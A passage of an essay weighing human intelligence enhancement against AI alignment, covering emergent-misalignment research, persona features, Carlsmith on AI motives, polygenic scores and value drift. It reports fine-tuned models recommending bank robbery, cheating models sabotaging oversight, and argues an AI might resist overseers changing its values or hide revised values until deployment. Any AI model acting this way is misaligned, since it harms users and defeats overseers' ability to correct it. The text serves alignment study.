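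Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on the different kinds of answer and tested each copy on 44 unrelated questions. A second model graded the replies and counted a reply as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent towards humans or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

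The copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, unlike those trained on correct answers. One copy, trained only on bad advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded inaccurate answers had a similar effect on another model, even though the only feedback was a score. A score conveys far less information than thousands of written examples, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the training was drawing on something already in the model.

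To look for it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the ten that controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", responded mainly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Increasing this feature in the original GPT-4o made the model malicious, and decreasing it in the misaligned copies reduced the misbehaviour.

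Their explanation is that a model learns to represent many characters, including villains, from the text it first trains on. A villain would give bad advice, so training the model on bad advice makes its representation of a villain more active, and the model then shows the villain's other traits too.

The damage was easy to reverse. After further fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of the insecure-code model's replies were misaligned. When the model was instead fine-tuned on the same amount of unrelated but correct health advice, the rate was 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours didn't fully return to their original level.

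The effect also has limits. When the researchers mixed good and bad examples, at least 25% of the health answers had to be wrong, or at least 75% of the code insecure, before the model became misaligned. Models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

People don't seem to change in quite this way. A mechanic who gives customers bad advice for a month may well become more dishonest in general, but it would be strange if he also began telling strangers to rob banks. One explanation is that inborn drives keep a person's character steady and a model has no equivalent. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because fine-tuning changes a model's network directly, and nobody can do that to the mechanic's brain, either to corrupt him or to restore him with 120 good examples.

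### Characters learned from text

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI assistant Claude, generalize this explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their account, a language model first learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Further training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

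A variation on the insecure-code experiment supports them. When the user's request explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same answers no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. Adding security holes nobody asked for suggests malice, while adding them on request suggests only a willingness to follow instructions. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play.

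Several later experiments suggest that these characters come from the original text.

- Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four models whose weights are public. Increasing single features made previously aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of cases. When the researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.
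- *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed one model, OLMo-3 7B, through 17 stages of its initial training. Internal patterns that correspond to traits such as "evil" appeared early and stayed stable.
- Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning partly predicted which questions it would answer badly afterwards.

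Emotions show a similar pattern. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), researchers detected emotional content in the internal activity of language models. They did so equally well in models trained only to predict text and in models further trained as assistants. So learning to predict human writing is enough for a model to represent emotions, though representing grief may be very different from grieving.

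All this strengthens Millidge's case. Models learn whole characters from human writing, not just which acts people condemn, and their internal representations of those characters affect what they do. But human writing contains bad characters as well as good ones. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) raises the worry that an assistant's character may be pieced together from many writers, including values that nobody meant to give it. The paper proposes shaping the character from the start of training instead of leaving it until the end.

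There is some evidence that developers can improve the mixture. Marks and colleagues report an experiment in which more descriptions of well-behaved AI in the initial training text led to a better-behaved assistant, and more descriptions of malign AI led to a worse one. They especially favor writing new material about traits that human stories rarely portray, such as being comfortable with being switched off or knowing how to cooperate with many copies of oneself. Millidge's thesis is limited here because human culture contains too little about these traits for a model to learn them from it.

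None of these experiments refutes Yudkowsky and Soares. An actress given a different script will also play a villain convincingly, and some of the misaligned replies do sound like a comic-book villain's. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. The model may have purposes of its own and play the Assistant only when that serves them. Or it may work like a simulator with no purposes of its own, in which case there is only the character to align. The two would behave alike as long as the model with its own purposes had reason to stay in character.

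### Does a safe AI need human-like motives?

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues, in reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, that AI systems might be safe even if they don't acquire human motives. He wrote the essay shortly before starting a job at Anthropic and says in it that he speaks only for himself.

In Carlsmith's summary of their argument, training gives an AI a tangle of strange drives, so the world it would most like to create has almost no value for humans, and a superintelligence could take over and create that world. Carlsmith isn't sure that the drives will be so strange, since models learn concepts such as honesty early and their motives may form from these concepts. Evolution couldn't build our ancestors' motives from the concept of genetic fitness, because they had no such concept. Still, he finds it quite plausible that a close look at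 how today's systems make decisions would reveal something alien.

Carlsmith's main reply is that the argument applies to an AI that people would trust to run the future without correction, which Yudkowsky calls a sovereign. A sovereign would need almost exactly the right values, because pursuing slightly wrong ones to an extreme could ruin everything. An AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power can have odder motives. Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to honest behaviour throughout training. The second AI is dangerous only if the two concepts lead to different behaviour in a situation it actually meets, and that difference leads to catastrophe. He compares this with image classifiers, which can make mistakes no human would make and still recognise cats reliably enough to be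 useful.

On this view, the most important motives concern actions rather than distant outcomes. An AI with a rule against lying would refuse to tell a lie now, even if refusing meant it would tell five lies later. It wouldn't need to want the same future as people do, as long as it rejected certain ways of getting the future it did want.

Such rules may fail, because an AI that is determined to reach some goal may find a harmful route they don't cover, or decide that the goal is worth breaking a rule for. Carlsmith points out that these problems arise even for an AI with very human ideas of virtue, but strange motives also make it harder to predict how an AI will behave in a situation unlike its training. His argument also assumes that developers can rule out an AI that behaves well in training only to mislead them. He thinks relying on alien minds that are smarter than people would be extremely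 dangerous, and wants any such period to be short.

By this standard, human-like values matter more for an enhanced researcher than for an AI assistant. Nobody would expect her to let colleagues switch her off or rewrite her values, so her colleagues would have to rely on her conscience and her institution's limits. People could get by with an assistant that had stranger motives if it reliably accepted correction. But an assistant that follows instructions can do great harm if the person giving them has bad values, so the people instructing it would need decent values.

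## Would selecting for intelligence also change people's values?

An enhanced researcher's colleagues would have to rely on her conscience, so it matters whether the procedure that made her intelligent also changed it. With embryo selection and germline editing, this is largely a question about genetics, because a laboratory would choose or edit genomes by a polygenic score for intelligence, and those genomes would also affect many other traits.

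### Selecting on a score and training on a reward

Researchers build a polygenic score from a genome-wide association study. They collect DNA and test results from many people and estimate, for each of many common variants, how much higher or lower its carriers score on average. To score an embryo, they add up the estimates for the variants it carries. The laboratory keeps the embryos with the highest totals, much as a training program keeps the changes to a network that earn more reward. Both procedures select strongly for a high number that only partly tracks what people want.

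tsvibt's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* gives an idea of how partial the tracking is. Existing scores explain a little over 12% of the variance in IQ, which means a correlation of about 0.35 between score and IQ. tsvibt rounds this down to a third and concludes that raising the score by ten SDs would raise IQ by about 3.3 SDs, or 50 points. Leaving aside whether a laboratory could deliver such a gain, most of the push would go into whatever else the score happens to measure.

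Some of that is noise, but some may not be. A commenter on *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* wouldn't expect as many as 10% of enhanced people to be psychopaths unless many people in the genetic data had cheated on their tests or misreported their results. If cheats did well, the score would count variants that incline people to cheat as variants that make them clever, and the laboratory would select for both. This would be similar to what happened with jdp's model that learned to write only "yes".

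The side effects of selection also depend on the proxy used for intelligence. Years of schooling are easier to record than intelligence, so geneticists have much larger samples for schooling. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, a review, describes a study that split the genetics of schooling into a part shared with performance on a cognitive test and a remainder. Variants in the cognitive part tended to go with a lower risk of schizophrenia, and those in the remainder with a higher risk. Selecting for schooling would therefore favor some variants that raise the risk along with others that lower it. *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* reports a more general warning from Turley and colleagues that selecting embryos for one trait can shift another.

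Selection and training can also both produce cases beyond those anyone has checked. By tsvibt's figures, only one person in a trillion would have a genetic score seven SDs above the mean, so nobody has ever had a score ten SDs above it. Researchers have checked the sum of small genetic effects only on ordinary people, just as developers have checked a model only in the situations they thought to test. However, about one person in 2,000 has an IQ of 150, so a woman who got that IQ through selection would be unusual mainly in how she came by it. Nobody has any experience of people with IQs in the 300s, which Millidge discusses.

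The parallel breaks down because embryo selection can only reshuffle genetic variants that living people already carry, while training can build into a network almost anything that earns reward. People have grown up, held jobs and raised children with these variants. kh adds that the current gene pool contains a limited stock of "genetic ideas" for raising intelligence, and that it would be very hard to write a new human learning algorithm into the genome. A selected child should therefore still have the inborn social drives that Byrnes describes, though perhaps in different strengths. Germline editing has the same protection if it introduces only variants that are already common.

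An embryo also can't exploit flaws in a polygenic score, because the score is a fixed sum and the embryo has no behaviour. A model in training makes millions of attempts, and training reinforces any that happen to exploit a flaw in the reward. Anyone with the right data can work out before selection how a polygenic score correlates with a second trait.

Whole-brain emulation is closer to training in this respect. tsvibt thinks it is much more likely to cause value drift than the other methods are. The structures beneath the cortex matter a lot for values, and they are harder to model accurately because they are more varied than the cortex. An impatient team might model them badly. The team would also fill gaps in its knowledge by trial and error until the emulation worked, which means optimising a mind for performance and hoping that its values are preserved.

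### How far would a second trait move?

Many genetic variants affect more than one trait, which geneticists call pleiotropy. The genetic correlation between two traits, which runs from −1 to +1, measures how far the genetic tendencies towards them go together across the whole genome. *Personality Genomics* (Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues, 2025) explains that a genetic correlation can arise because the same biological pathway affects both traits or because one trait influences the other.

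Animal and plant breeders have long used a simple formula for what happens to a second trait when they select on a first:

shift in second trait = genetic correlation × shift in first trait

Each shift here is measured in genetic SDs, which are SDs of the part of the trait that comes from genes. If a trait's heritability is h², one genetic SD equals √h² ordinary SDs. Breeders use the term "correlated response" for the shift in one trait caused by selecting for another.

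In an invented example, a laboratory raises intelligence by 3.3 ordinary SDs, and the heritability of intelligence is 0.7. One genetic SD is then √0.7, or about 0.84 ordinary SDs, so the increase is 3.3 ÷ 0.84, or about 3.9 genetic SDs. If an antisocial trait has a genetic correlation of +0.1 with intelligence, it rises by about 0.39 genetic SDs. If that trait's heritability is 0.4, the rise equals 0.39 × √0.4, or about 0.25 ordinary SDs.

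A quarter of an SD sounds harmless, and for the average person it would be. But suppose that the 1% of people with the highest levels of the trait are dangerous. On a bell curve they lie more than 2.33 SDs above the mean. When the whole curve moves up by 0.25 SDs, about 1.9% of people lie beyond that point, so the number of dangerous people has nearly doubled. The sign of the correlation matters just as much:

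| Assumed genetic correlation with intelligence | Shift in the antisocial trait | Share past the 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | up 1.0 SD | about 9% |
| +0.1 | up 0.25 SD | about 1.9% |
| −0.1 | down 0.25 SD | about 0.5% |
| −0.4 | down 1.0 SD | about 0.04% |

The correlation would have to be slightly above +0.4 to reach the 10% that the commenter on kh's note considered "a bit high".

The formula assumes that genetic effects add up linearly, however strong the selection. This assumption is less secure for personality than for most traits. Schwaba and colleagues note that identical twins who grow up together are often more than twice as similar in personality as fraternal twins. If the effects simply added up, identical twins should be at most twice as similar, since they share twice as much of the DNA that varies. Some variants may therefore matter only in combination with others,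 and selection would produce combinations that nobody has had before. A less worrying explanation, which Schwaba and colleagues also mention, is that twins may exaggerate their similarities and differences when they fill in questionnaires.

The example also assumes that the curve keeps its shape and that errors in the intelligence score are unrelated to the antisocial trait. Purely random errors would do little harm. If 10,000 variants mattered equally, random errors in their estimates would typically have a correlation of about 0.01 (1/√10,000) with any other trait's genetics. Even a shift of ten SDs would then move the other trait by only about 0.1 genetic SDs.

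Systematic errors in a score, such as the cheats' contribution, could raise the antisocial trait even if intelligence itself had no connection with it. If these errors gave the score a correlation of 0.05 with the trait, a push of ten SDs would raise the trait by half an SD, and about 3.4% of people would then be past the threshold. A correlation of 0.025 would be enough to produce the 1.9% in the table, and a study would need about 12,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. Genetic databases are large enough, but they can be used for this only if someone has measured the antisocial trait in the people whose DNA they hold.

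### Genetic correlations with intelligence

In the most relevant study, antisocial behaviour had a genetic correlation of −0.40 with intelligence and −0.46 with years of schooling, which is reassuring. *Uncovering the genetic architecture of broad antisocial behavior* (Tielbeek, Uffelmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 28 samples totalling 85,359 people. The samples used different measures, including symptoms of conduct disorder (a diagnosis for persistently aggressive or rule-breaking children), aggressive behaviour and delinquency. Family studies put the heritability of antisocial behaviour at about 0.5, close to the 0.4 in the example.

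There are good reasons to doubt that enhanced people belong in the bottom row of the table, with about one dangerous person in 2,200 instead of one in 100, as this correlation suggests. Part of the correlation may not be biological. If children in poor neighbourhoods do worse on tests and get into more trouble, any variant that is more common in those neighbourhoods will seem to affect both traits. Geneticists can check for this by comparing siblings, because each child inherits one of a parent's two copies of a gene at random. Schwaba and colleagues report that the genetic findings on ordinary personality traits mostly hold up in such comparisons, but that findings on rule-breaking and impulsive behaviour are more confounded.

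Intelligence may also reduce crime without making anyone kinder. A clever boy is likely to do well at school and have a career to protect, so he has more to lose from a knife fight. If this explains why more intelligent people commit fewer crimes, selection would produce people with fewer convictions but no more sympathy than anyone else. It would do nothing about the embezzler who behaves impeccably for years. Measures such as convictions and childhood conduct disorder often miss such people anyway, and cleverer offenders may get caught less often.

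*Genome-wide association study of antisocial personality disorder diagnostic criteria* comes somewhat closer to measuring psychopathy, because it counted symptoms of a disorder that involves persistent disregard for other people. People with a higher genetic risk tended to have less education, which is again reassuring. But the study had only 3,217 participants, all dependent on alcohol, and education is not the same as intelligence.

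Personality questionnaires give less encouraging results. Psychologists commonly describe personality by five broad traits, and the one closest to decency is agreeableness, which covers compassion, respectfulness and trust. *Associations Between Polygenic Scores for Cognitive and Non-cognitive Factors of Educational Attainment* reports more results from the study that split the genetics of schooling into cognitive and non-cognitive parts. Variants in the non-cognitive part tended to make people more agreeable, conscientious and outgoing. The cognitive part, which a laboratory would select on, had negative or near-zero correlations with these traits.

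Variants that raise intelligence seem to go with much less antisocial behaviour but no more compassion, and possibly slightly less. One possible explanation is that intelligence mainly gives people better options and more foresight, but the two kinds of study also used different people and measures, which could account for the difference. The split is also rough. The review of genetics and intelligence notes that it relied on one short test, so some real ability ended up in the remainder, which still has a genetic correlation of 0.31 with other measures of intelligence.

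Other findings suggest modest changes in mood and curiosity. *Genome-wide association study of positive and negative affect reveals shared genetic architecture* reports a genetic correlation of −0.19 between cognitive ability and negative feelings. The correlation with positive feelings was −0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. In *Cognitive Capacity Genome-Wide Polygenic Scores Identify Individuals with Slower Cognitive Decline*, people with higher polygenic scores for cognitive ability were more open to experience, a trait that includes curiosity and imagination. Some of the scores were also associated with lower neuroticism.

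Direct measurement suggests that variants for higher cognitive ability tend to lower the risk of schizophrenia. This holds even though those variants are linked to openness, and Schwaba and colleagues report that variants for openness tend to raise the risk of nearly all the psychiatric disorders they examined. Two correlations don't establish a third unless they are very strong, so a laboratory would have to measure each trait it cared about against the score it meant to use.

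### Could a laboratory select for kindness as well?

When selecting for one trait causes an unwanted change in another, breeders can select on both at once. A laboratory might accept a slightly smaller gain in intelligence and reject embryos with low genetic scores for agreeableness. But these scores predict agreeableness poorly. *Robust inference and widespread genetic correlates from a large-scale genetic association study* (Schwaba, Clapp Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) analysed the five personality traits in samples of between 611,000 and 1.14 million people. Its score for agreeableness explained only 1.0% of the variance in new samples, the lowest of the five, compared with 3.6% for extraversion.

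An accuracy of 1.0% means a correlation of 0.1. To offset a fall of 0.25 SDs in agreeableness, the laboratory would therefore have to raise the agreeableness score by 2.5 SDs, using effort that could have gone into intelligence. That may be feasible for someone who can raise a score by ten SDs, but it would be hopeless for parents choosing among a handful of embryos.

Even this weak score is related to conduct that matters. In a group of young Americans at risk of delinquency, those with lower genetic scores for agreeableness and higher scores for neuroticism were more likely to have been suspended from school, run away from home, or pulled a knife or gun on someone.

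Agreeableness also seems to mean different things in different places. Its genetic associations were less consistent across groups of people than those of the other four traits, with an average correlation of 0.72 compared with 0.90. *Personality Genomics* gives a hypothetical example in which the same variants make people sarcastic in Britain and America, but only Americans count sarcasm as disagreeable. A laboratory that selected for agreeableness using American data might then select against sarcasm. And an agreeable person isn't necessarily a good one, since someone who trusts others and hates conflict may go along with a bad employer.

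The study has since appeared in *Nature*. Nature Asia's press release on the published version, *Genetic variants associated with human personality* (2026), reports that measured common variants account for 7.4% to 10.6% of the variation in each trait. A score built from those variants could explain roughly that much at most, and larger studies should bring the score for agreeableness closer to that limit. Twin studies attribute 30% to 60% of the variation to genes as a whole. Larger samples alone won't close the gap between the two estimates, some of which probably comes from rare variants that the studies don't measure, variants that matter only in combination, and unreliable questionnaires. Whether a score will ever capture conscience, as distinct from good manners, depends on which questions the questionnaires include.

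The most useful new evidence would be genetic correlations, estimated from siblings, between intelligence and traits such as callousness, with those traits rated by people who know the participants well. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) offers evidence that polygenic scores for cognitive ability reflect direct genetic effects and not just family circumstances, which makes the intelligence side of the comparison more reliable. The comparison still needs a good measure of callousness in a very large number of families.

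### Are more intelligent people more cooperative?

Economists have studied this question without genetics, by observing how people of different intelligence treat each other when money is at stake. A common test is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players separately choose to cooperate or defect in each round. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. In a single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

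Repetition changes this, because a player can punish a defector in later rounds. If there is always a 75% chance of another round, a game lasts four rounds on average, and two players who always cooperate can expect 12 each. Someone who defects against a player who never forgives it can expect 5 in the first round and 1 in each of about three more, or 8 in all. If the chance of another round is only 25%, the expected totals are 4 for cooperating and about 5.3 for defecting, so defecting is the better choice.

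In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), the economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos split participants into two groups by their scores on a test of abstract reasoning and had each group play games of this kind. Both groups cooperated at similar rates at first. With practice, the more intelligent group came to cooperate almost all the time, while cooperation in the other group declined. This difference disappeared when another round was less likely. Agreeableness and conscientiousness also increased cooperation, but only for a while.

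In later work on repeated games, the same economists attributed much of the difference to mistakes. Less intelligent players more often failed to carry out their strategy, and one accidental defection can set off a long series of reprisals.

These large effects are good news for a team of enhanced researchers who have to work together for years, but they are much less informative about how such people would treat anyone else. The more intelligent players cooperated when it benefited them and stopped when it didn't, as one would expect from people who understand their own interests. This also fits the pessimistic view that human friendliness is largely a way of getting on with people of similar power. Someone vastly more capable than her neighbours may have little to fear from their reprisals, much like a player in the final round, who can stop cooperating without being punished later.

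A more relevant experiment would give one player all the power, for instance by letting her divide money with a stranger who can't refuse or retaliate, and compare players of different intelligence from similar backgrounds. This would test whether intelligence makes people more generous when they have nothing to gain by it, although the participants would still be ordinary people playing for small sums.

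### Algernon's law

Evolution gives a more general reason to suspect that extra intelligence has a hidden disadvantage. It had a very long time to improve the human brain. If some small change would have made people more intelligent without any disadvantage, and more intelligent people had more surviving children, the change should have spread long ago. This argument is known as Algernon's law, after the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically enhanced intelligence doesn't last. In tsvibt's version, any change to the brain that evolution could have made but didn't is neutral or harmful for reproductive success. So a change that raises intelligence must either have some disadvantage or be one that evolution couldn't have made.

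tsvibt lists several ways round it:

- Selection in a laboratory can be stronger than natural selection, which never manages to remove all the slightly harmful mutations that people carry.
- Evolution may recently have worked against intelligence above a certain level.
- Engineers may have better ideas for improving a mind, and they have materials that evolution lacked, such as metal wires and unlimited electricity.
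- Some old disadvantages hardly matter now. A brain that burns more energy was a danger in a famine but is no great burden to someone with a refrigerator.
- People may care less about reproductive success than evolution did, so to speak, and be glad to trade some of it for intelligence.

The first and most comforting exception is that people may differ in intelligence mainly because they carry different amounts of minor genetic damage. A laboratory could then remove the damage without giving up anything useful. There is some evidence for this. The large personality study found that variants linked to personality are concentrated in genes that tolerate serious damage badly, and takes this as a sign that natural selection has been removing such variants. Other researchers have found the same pattern for cognitive ability. But since the pattern applies to personality too, removing the damage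 might change people's characters as well as their intelligence, and it isn't obvious in which direction.

The last exception matters most for values. Algernon's law predicts a loss of reproductive success, but a change that reduces someone's reproductive success may still benefit other people. Reducing antisocial behaviour may be an example. Tielbeek and colleagues found a genetic correlation of −0.58 between antisocial behaviour and age at first birth, so variants associated with less antisocial behaviour also tend to be associated with having children later. Other things being equal, people who have children later leave fewer descendants. Selecting for these variants would therefore lower reproductive success, as Algernon's law predicts, while making people behave better towards others.

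The law is a reason to look for costs, but it doesn't show whether a loss of kindness is among them. Geneticists could look by comparing siblings with different scores for intelligence on traits such as fertility, sleep, friendship and mental illness. A cost that showed up only in fertility or appetite would favour the harmless exceptions. Signs of coldness in the higher-scoring siblings would be a serious warning. tsvibt doesn't want to go beyond about seven SDs, because he sees many risks in changing the process that creates humans and thinks further gains would be unnecessary.

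### Does value drift limit human intelligence?

The blogger bhauth has suggested that value drift limits human intelligence. On this hypothesis, evolution could have produced more intelligent people, but they would have been too likely to stop caring about the things that led their ancestors to survive and have children.

Selecting for intelligence could change people's values partly through the inborn rewards discussed earlier. These rewards are fairly crude, and people learn from them what to want. A more powerful learner can find more ways of satisfying the same drives, including many that did not exist while those drives were evolving. Such a person may come to prefer number theory to courtship, or reason themselves out of wanting children. If that happened often enough, genes for still greater intelligence would die out, even if growing and feeding a bigger brain took no extra resources.

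If bhauth is right, the case for enhancement loses some of its appeal. Its supporters want to raise intelligence and keep human values, but on this hypothesis evolution stopped raising intelligence roughly where further gains would have begun to change those values. The drift would be away from what helps people reproduce, though, and people can lose interest in marriage or children without becoming less decent. More worryingly, whatever weakens the desire to have children might also weaken sympathy or shame, since those are inborn drives too.

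The genetic correlations give little support to a strong version of the hypothesis. If raising intelligence regularly upset people's motives, the genetic variants that raise it should be associated with more schizophrenia, misery and antisocial behaviour, but they are associated with less of all three. There is weak evidence the other way: close relatives of people with schizophrenia tend to be more creative if they carry more of its genetic risk. This suggests a trait that helps in small amounts and does great harm in large ones, as a limit of this kind would require. The evidence is weak because it concerns creativity rather than intelligence, and because symptoms such as hearing voices are different from having unusual goals.

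The commenter who was willing to hand the future to ten clones of himself thinks greater intelligence could shift people's goals somewhat, and he proposes a more direct test using data from existing people. Anger appears in small children, whose brains have learned very little, whereas sexuality and defiance of parents emerge at puberty, when people are already capable learners with their own ideas. If capable learners tend to turn inborn drives into odd goals, identical twins should differ more in the drives that appear at puberty than in their tempers, and puberty should take stranger forms in more intelligent teenagers.

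The second prediction is the better one. Twins have more separate experiences as they grow older, so they might differ more in their teenage interests for reasons unrelated to intelligence. A link between intelligence and unusual adolescent motives would be harder to attribute to other causes, particularly if it held between siblings. It still wouldn't be conclusive, because clever teenagers often have different friends and read different books.

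If human intelligence was instead limited because mothers couldn't safely give birth to babies with larger heads, or because hungry families couldn't feed larger brains, then the most intelligent people alive should have ordinary motives, and modern medicine and plentiful food should already have removed much of the obstacle. Researchers could compare the goals of people with IQs around 150 with those of their less intelligent siblings. Finding no difference would make value drift a less plausible result of enhancement on the modest scale that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. But drift might begin only at levels of intelligence that nobody has reached, in which case no study of living people could detect it.

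## Would a mind keep its values while becoming far more intelligent?

An adult whose brain cells are edited, an emulated person, and a finished AI system that developers continue to train all have existing values they could lose. Starting with good values helps these minds only if those values last. This problem doesn't arise for a child who grows from a selected embryo, because the child has no earlier values to lose.

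One argument is that an intelligent mind will preserve its own values. Scott Alexander illustrates it with a story about Gandhi in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012). Gandhi refuses a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer, even for a million dollars, because he doesn't want people to die and knows that they would if he took it.

The same argument applies to values other than pacifism. A mind can judge a change to its goals only by the goals it has at the time, and a future self with different goals will usually do worse by that standard. A miser has the same reason to refuse a pill that would make him generous. Whether such stability is good therefore depends on the values. The philosophers Dale and Saad (2024) point out in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that many possible values would give an AI system a reason to stop its overseers from changing those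 values.

Gandhi's decision is easy because the pill affects only what he wants. Suppose instead that it would double his abilities but might, with probability p, also make him cruel. If he does one unit of good now, after taking the pill he would do two units of good with probability 1 − p and two units of harm with probability p, for an average of 2 − 4p units of good. This is more than one when p is below a quarter, so a Gandhi who cared only about saving lives could still take a pill with a 20% chance of making him a killer. He might refuse anyway, since nobody can undo a murder, but he needs some idea of p to weigh the risk.

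### Many small steps

In the next part of Alexander's story, Gandhi is again offered a million dollars, this time to take a pill that lowers his reluctance to kill by only 1%. With 99% of his pacifism he still wouldn't kill anybody, and he could give the money to charity, so he accepts. After thinking it over, he might take as many as five pills. But when he decides about the sixth, he has only 95% of his original reluctance, and 90% now seems fine to him. If he accepts a loss of five more points each time, he reaches zero after twenty rounds, without ever having agreed to lose more than five points at once.

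This happens because each Gandhi judges the next pill by his current values. By the original Gandhi's values, the sixth pill is one too many. Alexander suggests that Gandhi pick a limit beforehand and bind himself to it, for example by giving his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes more than five. Alexander calls this a Schelling fence, an arbitrary line that holds because someone has credibly committed to defending it.

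A fence would be harder to maintain during enhancement than with Gandhi's pills. Each round of enhancement might make a person more persuasive, whereas the pills don't make Gandhi any better at talking his friend into returning the possessions. A limit that persuasion can't change would be safer, such as a fixed supply of five doses from a clinic that never makes more.

The story also shows how much foresight the original argument requires. Each version of Gandhi knows exactly what the next pill will do to him, but he fails to consider what he will choose after it has changed him.

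### Can minds foresee changes in their own values?

People can sometimes foresee that a change would alter their values. Someone who won't try heroin because of what she might come to want is reasoning just as Gandhi does. But she knows what heroin does because other people have taken it, and many changes are harder to predict. People take a lucrative job for two years, intending to leave for something more useful, and then find that they no longer want to.

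The first person to try a new form of enhancement would have no predecessors to learn from, but the tenth could ask the previous nine. The tenth should also ask those people's families and oldest friends, because people whose values have shifted may be content with their new ones.

For much of an AI system's training, the argument doesn't apply. The network starts with no values to protect and doesn't choose how its weights change. A finished model may have values to protect, but it ordinarily has no control over further training. The experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that it might choose badly even if it did. A well-behaved model deciding whether to train on bad advice about car maintenance might expect to get worse at car maintenance, but it would have little reason to expect that it would also start recommending bank robbery.

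Outsiders may be able to supply some of the missing foresight, since Zhang and colleagues could partly predict from a model's internal activity which questions it would later answer badly. Researchers could also test the model's own foresight by asking it before fine-tuning how it will answer a set of questions afterwards, then comparing its predictions with its actual answers.

A model that did well on such a test would be better able to protect its values, whatever they were. Dale and Saad warn that this could go wrong if a system revises its values during training and expects its developers to object, because it would then have a reason to hide the revision until it is deployed. They compare the system to a child with a strict religious upbringing who begins to have doubts but doesn't pursue them until she is somewhere she can think freely.

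### Why emulation is the riskiest human route

The case for emulation as the safest route is that an exact emulation would start with exactly the original person's values, but even a close approximation would be hard to achieve. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* contrasts emulation with the other routes, which all modify a working human brain. An emulation team has to get a mind running from nothing, which tsvibt calls a "0-to-1 move" and considers harder, more speculative and riskier than modifying one that already works.

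Neuroscientists partly understand what happens inside a neuron in under a second. They know much less about processes that take more than about five seconds, which tsvibt thinks are necessary for the kind of thinking that matters. A team that built an emulation anyway would have to guess at what it didn't know and test the guesses. Testing the whole emulation would take enormous resources. Testing one part at a time would take fewer, but the team often won't know what that part should do by itself.

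Trial and error would then favour whatever makes the emulation work. Suppose the team has five rival models of one of the value-laden structures beneath the cortex. The emulation talks fluently and proves theorems with any of the five, but only one model leaves it as fond of its daughter as the original person was. Tests of fluency and mathematics, which psychopaths can also pass, can't identify that model, so a team relying on them has a four in five chance of choosing wrongly.

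Gandhi's kind of caution gives no protection here, because the person who volunteers for the scan agrees to a faithful copy, and neither she nor the team foresees the errors. The emulation may not notice them either. It would remember being kind and might sincerely say that it felt like the same person, so her daughter would be a better judge of whether its values had changed.

An emulation would start out no more intelligent than the person it copies, so programmers would have to change it further to make it more intelligent. The size of a skull would not limit these changes, as it does the other methods. Each change might also alter the emulation's values, and the team would again find it much easier to measure gains in ability than losses of anything else.

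None of this counts against a patient team that understood the deep structures before running anything. But a hurried team could produce a thinking system long before it produced one that cares.

### Where would reflection lead?

Even if a procedure doesn't damage a mind, the mind can still change its values by thinking about them. kh welcomes this in *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, arguing that reflection and self-endorsed development track humanity's correct values fairly well, and that improving human capabilities would consist of such development, without a handover to a mind built largely from scratch.

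kh doesn't mean that whatever happens is right. If some machine were likely to replace our society and fill space with tiny molecular squiggles, that wouldn't show that people had valued squiggles all along. But if people reflected carefully, understood more, became better versions of themselves and then decided in favour of squiggles, kh thinks it plausible that squiggles were right from the start.

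A lot depends on what "better" means. Gandhi also endorsed every step he took, though arguably a man who takes pills for money isn't reflecting. Stuart Armstrong (2013) gives a harder example, in which each step looks like moral progress. Armstrong 1 would like to be more altruistic. Armstrong 2, now more altruistic, makes himself perfectly impartial between humans and decides to care more about animals. Armstrong 3 wonders why he should value humans above animals at all. Armstrong doesn't trust where such a series of changes would take his own values.

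Armstrong's post, *Mahatma Armstrong CEVed to death*, criticized coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal for what to do with an extremely advanced AI that people could confidently align with complicated goals. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would do roughly what people alive now would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments, and had better self-knowledge and self-control. It would act only to the extent that most of them would want the same things. A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that CEV means what people would want if they were much smarter, whereas Armstrong described people acting on what they think they want now. That objection may answer his criticism of CEV, which is a calculation about hypothetical people. Enhancement would be more like Armstrong's series, because real people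 at each stage would decide about the next.

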